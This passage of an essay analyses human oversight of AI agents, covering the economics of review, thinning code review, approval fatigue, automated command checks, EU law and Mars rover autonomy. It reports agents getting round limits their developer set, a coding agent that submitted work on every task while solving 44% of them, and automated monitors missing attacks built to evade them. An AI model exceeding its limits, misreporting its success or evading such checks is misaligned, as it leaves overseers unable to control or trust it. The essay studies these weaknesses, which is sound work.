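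Asaro wrote in 2012 that a poorly trained person who confirms a stream of targets by pressing a button may be no better than an automaton. He therefore required the person to have time to deliberate, suitable training, enough information and responsibility for the outcome. The same danger counts against his own proposal, since a machine that advises a soldier under fire could easily end up making the decisions.

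The EU's highest court closed one loophole in Article 22 in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Without that ruling, the agency could say it only supplied a number, and the bank could say a member of staff made the decision. Legislators could write the same test into laws on firing and medical care, requiring companies to show that their reviewers had the evidence, the time to read it and the authority to reach a different result.

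## How much value is lost by keeping humans in charge?

The economic case for full autonomy starts from the cost of paying reviewers to read the evidence. If people must check everything agents produce, human time limits how much value agents can add, however good the agents become.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight to do the work and two for a colleague to check it. Agents then do the work ten times faster, while checking takes as long as before. The job now takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if checking takes a share r of the original time and agents speed up the rest s times, the total speed-up is

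1/(r + (1 − r)/s).

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/r, which is 5 in this case. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run when one part can't be sped up.

| Checking time for a job that took ten hours | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
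| 2 hours | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 1 hour | 5.6× | 9.3× | 10× |
| 12 minutes | 10× | 36× | 50× |
| None | 12.5× | 125× | No limit |

The bottom row gives the strongest economic argument for full autonomy. When agents are ten times faster, two hours of checking reduces the gain from 12.5 to 3.6. When they are a hundred times faster, it reduces the gain from 125 to 4.8. Keeping a person in the process therefore loses more value as agents improve, and a company that drops the check can undercut one that keeps it.

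The table also supports making checking faster. With agents only ten times faster, halving the checking time raises the speed-up to 5.6, more than infinitely fast agents could achieve with the original two hours of checking.

### Why firms may not wait for the checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. For every task, they compare the cost to automate it, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost to verify the work, which depends on people. In their model, the cost to verify equals w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake shows, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A faulty line of code may fail within milliseconds, while an investor can wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad investment. A longer wait raises the cost because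 whoever approves the work is responsible for any error until it shows.

The model divides tasks into four zones, based on whether they are cheap to automate (an agent costs less than the human wage) and affordable to verify (checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it).

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone, such as code with good tests | Runaway risk zone, such as a five-year business plan |
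| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone, such as fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone, such as negotiating a peace treaty |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. Catalini and colleagues also expect tasks to drift from the left column to the right, because experts learn by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If that time falls from 60% of their working lives to 20%, experience eventually falls to a third of its earlier level and every task costs three times as much to verify.

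Catalini and colleagues argue that scarce verification doesn't stop firms from deploying agents beyond the safe zone, because firms keep the savings from unchecked work while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose an agent saves a firm £50 on each task, a check that catches every error costs £30, and one unchecked task in a hundred does £10,000 of damage. The expected damage is £100 a task, far more than the check costs. But if customers and bystanders bear 90% of the damage, the firm expects to lose only £10. It then makes £40 a task without the check and £20 with it, while society loses an average of £50 per unchecked task.

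One estimate of the amount of bad output is (1 − τ)(1 − v)L, where L is the amount of work agents do, v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow what people intended. With τ at 0.9 and v at 0.7, 1,000 units of work include 30 bad ones. If τ stays the same but the work grows to 10,000 units and people can verify only 30% of it, the bad units rise to 700. Bad output can look like growth for years because it passes existing tests and fails only on things nobody measured.

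The theory comes close to assuming, rather than proving, that firms will behave this way, because its core equations make the amount of agent work grow in proportion to computing power, whether or not anyone can check the work. The argument about who bears the harm supports that assumption, but it depends on how much liability the law puts on firms, which the paper does not estimate from data.

### What happened when developers adopted agents

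Software is a good place to test the theory because the system records who reviewed what. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it into the main code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limits. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a control for other developments in the same months.

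Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI increased pull requests about 1.46 times. Most of the gain came as developers gained months of experience with the tools. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and two alternative methods gave much smaller average effects, one statistically indistinguishable from zero. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The company studied had unlimited AI budgets, so its gain is probably close to the best case.

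The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The shortage of reviewers did not hold the work back, as Catalini and colleagues would predict.

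Someone who favours full autonomy can argue that much of the old review may have been unnecessary, because nothing obvious went wrong. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, which are the slow failures that the theory predicts. Their data rule out a sudden collapse in quality but don't show whether quality will decline over the longer term.

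Thin review of AI-written code is common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found that humans typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, although a maintainer can read a change without recording a review.

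In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote much more than the amount of software they released. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%.

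The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair, because only the first figure includes unsupervised agents. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents cannot release software. Without them, code changes rose by 140%, which is still far more than 30%. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

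Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by saying that AI output and human effort complement each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, on a scale where zero means that more of one is useless without more of the other, and values above 1 mean that one can largely replace the other. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code raises output at the next stage by a factor of only

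(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which output rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.8, the limit is about 1.7. That is much lower than the fivefold limit from the first formula because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas the first formula lets people spend the hours they save on checking more work. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification. A company that moved its programmers into reviewing and testing would probably do better, and Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends shifting people to the end of the process.

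Full autonomy would not recover all of the missing value. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or people take time to find and adopt new software. Removing human reviewers would not solve either problem.

### Ways round the limit

A company can check only a sample of the work. If a person checks one job in ten, the average checking time in the first example falls from two hours to 12 minutes, and agents that are ten times faster then give a tenfold gain. Sampling is also a good way to estimate how often an agent fails. If a reviewer picks 300 jobs at random and finds no faults, the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But nine out of ten errors still go unseen, so sampling works much better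 for small, reversible mistakes than for rare disasters. Companies can also send the riskiest work to people and sample the rest, provided someone can tell in advance which work is risky.

Automated tests are better where someone can state exactly what a correct result looks like. A mathematical proof in a formal language is the ideal case, because a simple program can check every step. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification", and people can rely on the answer without understanding how the machine found it. The test has to be independent of the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. Tests also cover only what their authors thought to include, so an agent can pass them all and still produce something nobody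 wanted.

AI reviewers seem to offer the largest savings, since they cost little and their number can grow with the number of agents. So far they have not clearly saved human time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer, their maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found no support for the claim that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review. One possible reason, based on the interviews, is that teams with too much to review are the ones that turn to AI.

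AI reviewers may also share the agent's blind spots, a problem Zhu and Cai raise about AI critics. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its tasks, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes it can notice. If it can notice all of them, 0.5% of tasks end up wrong. If both models are blind to the same 40% of mistakes, 2.3% end up wrong, and a second reviewer of the same kind only brings this down to 2.0%. The company's records would still list every task as checked by two reviewers. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to rely on such reviews anyway, because machine checking will keep getting cheaper relative to an expert's time.

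They assume a large penalty for shared blind spots without measuring it, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. AI review should also be compared with the human review it replaces, which at He's company was often an approval without a comment. A company can reduce shared blind spots by using an AI reviewer from a different developer and giving it the original records instead of the agent's summary. It can also have a person check a random sample of what the AI reviewer passed, the only one of these measures that would show how large the blind spot is.

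Insurance changes which work is worth checking, though it doesn't make checking any faster. In the earlier example, a firm that had to insure against the full £10,000 of damage would face a premium of at least £100 for each unchecked task, so it would pay £30 for the check instead. If a mistake cost only £500, the expected loss would be £5 and a £30 check would not be worthwhile. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will sell guaranteed results and compete on their ability to cover the losses. However, insurers need a record of past losses to set sensible premiums, and no such record exists for new kinds of agent.

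### Which tasks need full autonomy to pay

The limit in the first formula comes from requiring a person to check every piece of work. A company can drop that requirement and keep effective control by limiting the agent's spending, restricting its access, checking a sample of its work and keeping the power to stop it. Agents that people still control can therefore provide much of the value that proponents of full autonomy want.

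| Task | What holds back the gain | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in well-tested software | Reading every change | Better tests, with people reading the risky changes |
| Answering a million customer requests | Reading every reply | Sampling, with a cap on refunds |
| Blocking a cyberattack within seconds | Human reaction time | Rules set in advance and review afterwards |
| Planning a ten-year research programme | Results take years, and checking the reasoning is nearly as much work as doing it | Only trusting the agent |

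The first three tasks need cheaper checking, or checking at a different time. Only the last needs nearly full autonomy to be worthwhile, because a careful review would use up most of the saving. It is also the task where the buyer is least able to tell whether the saving is real. Shareholders already trust chief executives with plans they can't check, as a proponent could fairly point out, but they choose executives partly on their record over many years, and can fire or sue them. An agent could build a record too, with many copies contributing at once, but the results of a ten-year plan would still take ten years.

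Probably no customer gains from being unable to switch an agent off. The economic case against keeping control is that control takes time. If setting limits, sampling the work and watching for trouble took 1% of the time the work originally took, output could rise at most a hundredfold, and a rival who dropped these checks would not face that limit. The difference could eventually matter a great deal in a race to build better AI. But in April 2026, a company with unlimited AI budgets and a mandate to double its output had at most roughly doubled it, so this lighter kind of control was slowing it very little.

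## Does human oversight work well enough to rely on?

Spending limits and sample checks may cost little, but they also have to work. Most opponents of full autonomy recommend semi-autonomous agents overseen by a person, so their case depends on that person overseeing them effectively. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, two of the four researchers behind the 2025 Hugging Face paper, have since argued that overseers usually can't do this, at least with agents as companies now build them. Automation researchers noticed the difficulty decades before anyone sold an AI agent.

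### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is about the people who monitor automatic machinery in places such as chemical plants. Engineers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, but they keep a person there to check the machine and take over when it fails. That person rarely does the job by hand any more, so they lose the skill, and they may not know what the machine was doing just before the fault. Operators of the most reliable machines get the least practice, so they may need the most training. Bainbridge also drew on earlier research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

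Ben Green applied a similar criticism to law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee government software, such as programs that score defendants or benefit claims. He found that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty software. An agency can answer any complaint by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official may end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

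Both arguments are based on older systems. Bainbridge wrote about industrial controls, and most of Green's evidence concerns programs that give an official a single score or recommendation. Unlike a control room, an agent can stop and ask for approval, so the user doesn't have to watch a screen constantly. But it may ask a hundred times in an afternoon, each time about one small step in a plan the user has only partly followed.

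### When the user is also the overseer

Unlike a control-room operator, whose job is to watch the plant, someone using an agent to fix a bug or return a pair of boots has to supervise it while trying to get that task done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think this double role asks too much of people. To approve a step properly, the user must judge whether it is correct, foresee what it could lead to and remember where it fits in the plan. The relevant information includes the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools and their inputs, and its exchanges with other agents. All of this arrives faster than anyone can read it, and the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to the action.

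Users stop paying close attention to the permission prompts they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had two ways to avoid the prompts. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, which takes work to maintain because every new ability needs configuring, or turn off all the prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

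Mitchell and colleagues add that people gradually get worse at tasks they hand over. They cite studies of declining skill and weaker critical thinking among people who use automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Beginners may never acquire the knowledge needed to spot an agent's mistakes. This is Bainbridge's irony again, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". The phrase somewhat overstates the evidence. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and writing an essay with a chatbot is very different from supervising an agent. The studies also suggest that people lose skill because they no longer do the work, which would happen whether or not they were supervising anything.

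The paper's most original argument is about training. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings as signals of success when they improve their systems, but a tired user who approves a plan after three seconds sends the same signal as one who read it carefully. If developers train on those signals, agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries will do better than agents that produce awkward but informative ones. The next version will then be harder to supervise, even if no developer intends this. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but don't show that it has happened. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, give some reason to think approvals are an unreliable signal. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, they warn designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and should not count as a stable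 preference.

### How much do overseers catch?

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, ran the largest test. In August 2026 it stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve individual commands and switched them to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each command, lets safe ones run and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked through a coding session with ordinary permission prompts, one of which the experimenters replaced with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

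People caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check caught 937 (89%). People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding a person behind the check would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. People should have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes were unrelated to the check's. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

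Fatigue explains only part of this. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Rest might bring a tired reviewer back to 17%, which is still very poor. Many prompts are also uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed. For instance, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

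Anthropic built the automated check and commissioned the study. The testers had little reason to care about a project that wasn't theirs, and people guarding their own files may do better. The company also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is only weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

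Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who do not work in software did much better. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who approved or refused every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The rate was higher than 13.6% probably because Yan described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal. Even under these conditions, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. In real use, bad requests are rare and mixed in with dozens of routine ones, which is closer to Anthropic's test.

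*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Reading the code is no substitute for reviewing actions, because a command that deletes data or copies a password may leave no trace in the finished program. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look at the agents' requests less, and there was no sign in the survey that they made up for it with other safeguards. The sample is not representative, and respondents may understate their carelessness.

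It is also unclear whether reviewers become careless or learn to trust a good tool. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, while comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because they would expect reviewers with justified trust to keep inspecting as closely. That reasoning is doubtful, since better code gives reviewers less to comment on and it is reasonable to inspect a reliable source less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether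 the agents' code improved.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when the false reassurance Green complains about would cancel the benefit of human review. Suppose reviewers stop 13.6% of an agent's dangerous actions, so that 86.4% go through. If the company feels safer and gives the agent 16% more opportunities to do damage, then 1.16 × 0.864 ≈ 1.00, and the harm is the same as with no reviewers. If people mistake this weak oversight for strong oversight and give the agent even more opportunities, the harm is greater than with no reviewers. With reviewers who catch 60%, the company could give the agent two and a half times as many opportunities before it lost the benefit.

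### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit, policing and the safety of some products. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

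Article 14 is more realistic than policies that only demand a human signature, and it also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. Awareness may not help much, though. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing of a problem probably didn't make developers less careful, but it didn't ensure that they reviewed actions closely.

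The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and its oversight requirement doesn't yet bind anyone. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even then, Article 14 won't cover many agents, because a coding assistant or a shopping agent is not usually a high-risk system.

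The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents take on long, complicated tasks. It recommends human decisions at a few points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, along with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. Operators can relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable. The agent must not be able to interfere with the stop mechanism, and operators should be able to undo its actions as well as halt it.

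This recommendation is sensible, but relaxing approvals as agents improve leads to Bainbridge's problem. By the time an agent is trusted to work alone, its operators may have spent a year without doing the task or making a difficult decision about it. Some of the contributors also work for companies that sell agents, which benefit commercially from fewer interruptions. The recommendation would be safer if it also required operators to stay in practice.

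### Redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and the organisations that deploy agents to take the overseer's attention as seriously as the agent's abilities. They do not ask for an end to semi-autonomous agents. Their proposals fall into six groups.

| Proposal | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Developer | The user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
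| Better-chosen decisions | Developer | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together |
| Monitoring the overseer | Both | Someone plants known errors and counts how many the overseer catches |
| Training | Deployer | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Deployer | Overseers take breaks, work in shifts and rotate |
| Job design | Deployer | The person who approves the work gains nothing from approving it |

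Adding friction to approvals discourages approval by reflex, practice without AI counters loss of skill, and breaks and rotation reduce fatigue. Planted errors could also help keep unreliable approvals out of training data, since developers could discard approvals from people who had just missed one. Mitchell and colleagues note that monitoring staff in this way is a form of surveillance that employers could misuse, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. All of these measures take human time, and the scarcity of that time limits the economic gain from agents.

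The paper collects these ideas from earlier research and adds a few of its own, but it does not test them on agents. They need testing, because a reasonable redesign can make oversight worse. In Yan's experiment, a second group of 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This should have saved their attention for the important cases, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for people who approved each action separately. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases as they came up, and they then said yes more often than the other group did. Yan recruited some of the second group later than the rest, so the comparison isn't perfectly random. People in both groups reported feeling highly in control,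 so a company would find it hard to learn from its users whether the safeguards work.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to bigger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. Users may reject a plan because it is inelegant rather than dangerous, so this doesn't prove that they catch more harm by reviewing plans, but it does suggest that they read them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to the code are also less casual about approving several kinds of risky action.

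### What follows from weak oversight

Weak approvals don't show that full autonomy is no worse than what exists now, though someone who favours it may conclude that they do. That conclusion assumes that overseers catch practically nothing and that approving actions is their only control. The first assumption is roughly right for a tired person reading shell commands, but wrong for someone judging plain requests to spend money. The second is false, because people also choose what an agent can reach, cap what it can spend, stop it and repair the damage. Anthropic's auto mode removes most of the approvals but keeps much of this other control. It is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocked commands in a row. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its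 experiment is therefore a good argument against relying on routine approvals, but not for agents that nobody controls.

Others draw the opposite lesson and want to restrain semi-autonomous agents as well. An opinion article on Mondaq, a site that publishes professional commentary, argues that the most complex agents already exceed people's capacity to oversee them. It advises most companies to hold off on using such agents where the consequences could be serious, until machines can monitor them well enough to put people back in charge. The article assumes that an agent's safety depends on someone noticing a mistake in time. This is true of an agent that has the passwords to a customer database and is restrained only by a prompt, but not of one whose bank refuses any payment above £500, because that limit applies whether or not anyone is watching.

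But limits depend on people too, and people set them badly. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of those rules in practice let it run nearly anything. In July, OpenAI's agents got round limits the company had deliberately set. The case for restraint is therefore strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and neither a firm limit nor a competent reviewer is there to prevent it.

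That leaves redesign, but someone has to show that the new arrangement works. Automated checks look promising, but catching 89% of dangerous commands is not enough if one missed command can destroy a company's records. In a separate test, Anthropic's check still missed 7% of attacks built to defeat it, even after the company had strengthened it. The check may also do worse against an agent trying to get past it than against dangerous commands that researchers have inserted.

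Green's solution was to require agencies to produce evidence that people can do the oversight they propose, and to let the public review that evidence before the software went into use. The same rule would suit AI agents, and planting errors is a practical way to gather the evidence. If an overseer catches all of 50 planted errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate for errors of that kind is below 6%, though the test doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Anthropic's testers would have caught about 7 of the 50. A company with overseers like that should not let its agent take irreversible actions, whatever the approval records show.

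## What if no human can supervise?

Some machines work where even an alert overseer could not step in, because signals take too long, no signal is available, or events move faster than a person can react. An absolute ban on agents that people cannot correct or stop while they act would forbid these machines, including several that almost nobody objects to. They are the main difficulty for such a ban.

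### Too far, out of contact or too fast

Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. An operator on Earth sees events on Mars after that delay, and a reply takes as long again to arrive.

An underwater vehicle may have no link to its operators. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a short distance, sound goes further but carries little data, and a vehicle beneath an ice shelf can't surface to call them. In 2005 British researchers lost Autosub2, a robotic submarine, under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica and had no way to reach it.

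Sometimes the link works but people are too slow. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second hits a ship about 67 seconds after coming over the horizon 20 kilometres away. At three times that speed, it takes 22 seconds. Many warships therefore carry guns that, once the crew has switched them to automatic, can find, track and fire at a missile without anyone approving the shot. Some computer attacks also spread too quickly for people to respond in time. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet, at first doubled the number of machines it had infected about every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

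### How a Mars rover drives itself

NASA's Perseverance Mars rover is a well-documented example. In December 2025 a signal took about twenty minutes to reach it, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. When the rover steers itself, it covers roughly 93 metres an hour and checks the ground up to 15 metres ahead, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA. It would reach a rock first seen at that distance in about ten minutes, when the picture was only halfway to Earth.

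The operators therefore plan a whole drive, send it, and find out later how it went. They mark the route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints a program called AutoNav maps the ground from pairs of camera images and picks a path around obstacles. AutoNav detects only the shape of the ground, so it can classify a smooth patch of deep sand as safe to drive on. Planners have to mark such hazards by hand, along with sample tubes left on the ground and rocks that scientists want to study (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*).

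Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, report that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. In their breakdown by driving mode, the rover steered itself around obstacles for 75% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth, without reacting to obstacles, for 23%. The 90% figure seems to include stretches where the software assessed the ground but did not choose the path.

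Engineers also set numerical limits, and the rover halts if it exceeds them. At first, AutoNav could climb slopes of up to 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. That was enough for the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover could not use AutoNav at all. The team raised the limit after simulations showed that this would not harm the rover's overall performance.

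Another limit guards against wheel slip. The software compares successive images to work out how far the rover has moved, and halts the drive if the comparison keeps failing. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that the comparison failed 34 times, 42% of all such failures in the mission. The first two drives stopped early. For the third, planners switched off that safeguard and instead required one successful comparison every 20 metres, because the rover was built to free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres. The ground there was also firm.

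### When the rover stops and waits

Until this year, the most common limit on Perseverance's long drives was the rover's uncertainty about its position. Small errors add up, and after a long drive the estimate could be off by up to 35 metres. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the rover might then end its drive early because its software could not rule out a nearby hazard. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it to orbital images and replied with the correct position. Vandi Verma, the mission's chief engineer of robotics operations, summed up their message as "You're not lost, you're safe. Keep going". The exchange could take a day or more.

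In February 2026 the rover began doing the matching itself, in about two minutes and to within 25 centimetres. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma et al., 2026) describes how slowly the team allowed this. Engineers first showed that the program could run without affecting the rest of the rover, and then tried it on old images from Mars. Next they ran it in "shadow mode", in which it calculated a position that the rover did not use. The program runs at least twice each time, and the rover's main computer rejects the answer if the runs disagree. In one test the results differed by a millimetre and the rover rejected both. The team later traced the difference to damaged memory and relaxed the tolerance to 10 centimetres.

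JPL says operators can now order drives of potentially unlimited length. Before the change, no drive plan had run for more than three Martian days without human review, and the longest such drive covered 699.9 metres. The new program still needs a map that engineers send in advance, so the engineers still decide how far the rover can go without getting lost.

Scheduling on the Perseverance rover followed a similar course. Since 5 October 2023, an onboard planner has rearranged activities when one finishes early or the battery runs low (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The planner raised the rover's scientific output by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Its development began in 2016 (JPL, 2025), seven years before it went into service.

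Mars rovers still rely on engineers on Earth to deal with unusual trouble. When Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, engineers needed 39 Martian days to work out how to free it, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) judges that onboard software still cannot handle such situations. Its twin, Spirit, drove into soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*).

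### A route planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025 Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used the same images and data as human planners. It identified boulders, bedrock and sand ripples from orbital images and slope measurements, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own drafts and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

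JPL's announcement describes a route made without input from human planners, but Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images that the model had not received showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the route. Anthropic also reports that the engineers expect to halve their planning time, but it has an obvious interest in that figure, which is based on two drives.

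These trials changed supervision much less than the phrase "AI-planned drive" suggests. Claude did the planning on Earth, where people had time to examine its work, and the rover's older software did the driving. The drives show that a language model can take over some of the planning when experts check the result before the rover moves. They are not evidence for putting the model on board, where that check would disappear. JPL's Matt Wallace imagines intelligent systems inside rovers and drones, but those would need a separate justification.

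### Remote Agent, 1999

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test new technology. Remote Agent received general goals from the ground and worked out how to meet them. According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, if the camera stopped responding, the program would turn it off and on again. If that failed, it would make a new plan that still met the goals, and if the problem was too serious, it would give up and wait for help from Earth.

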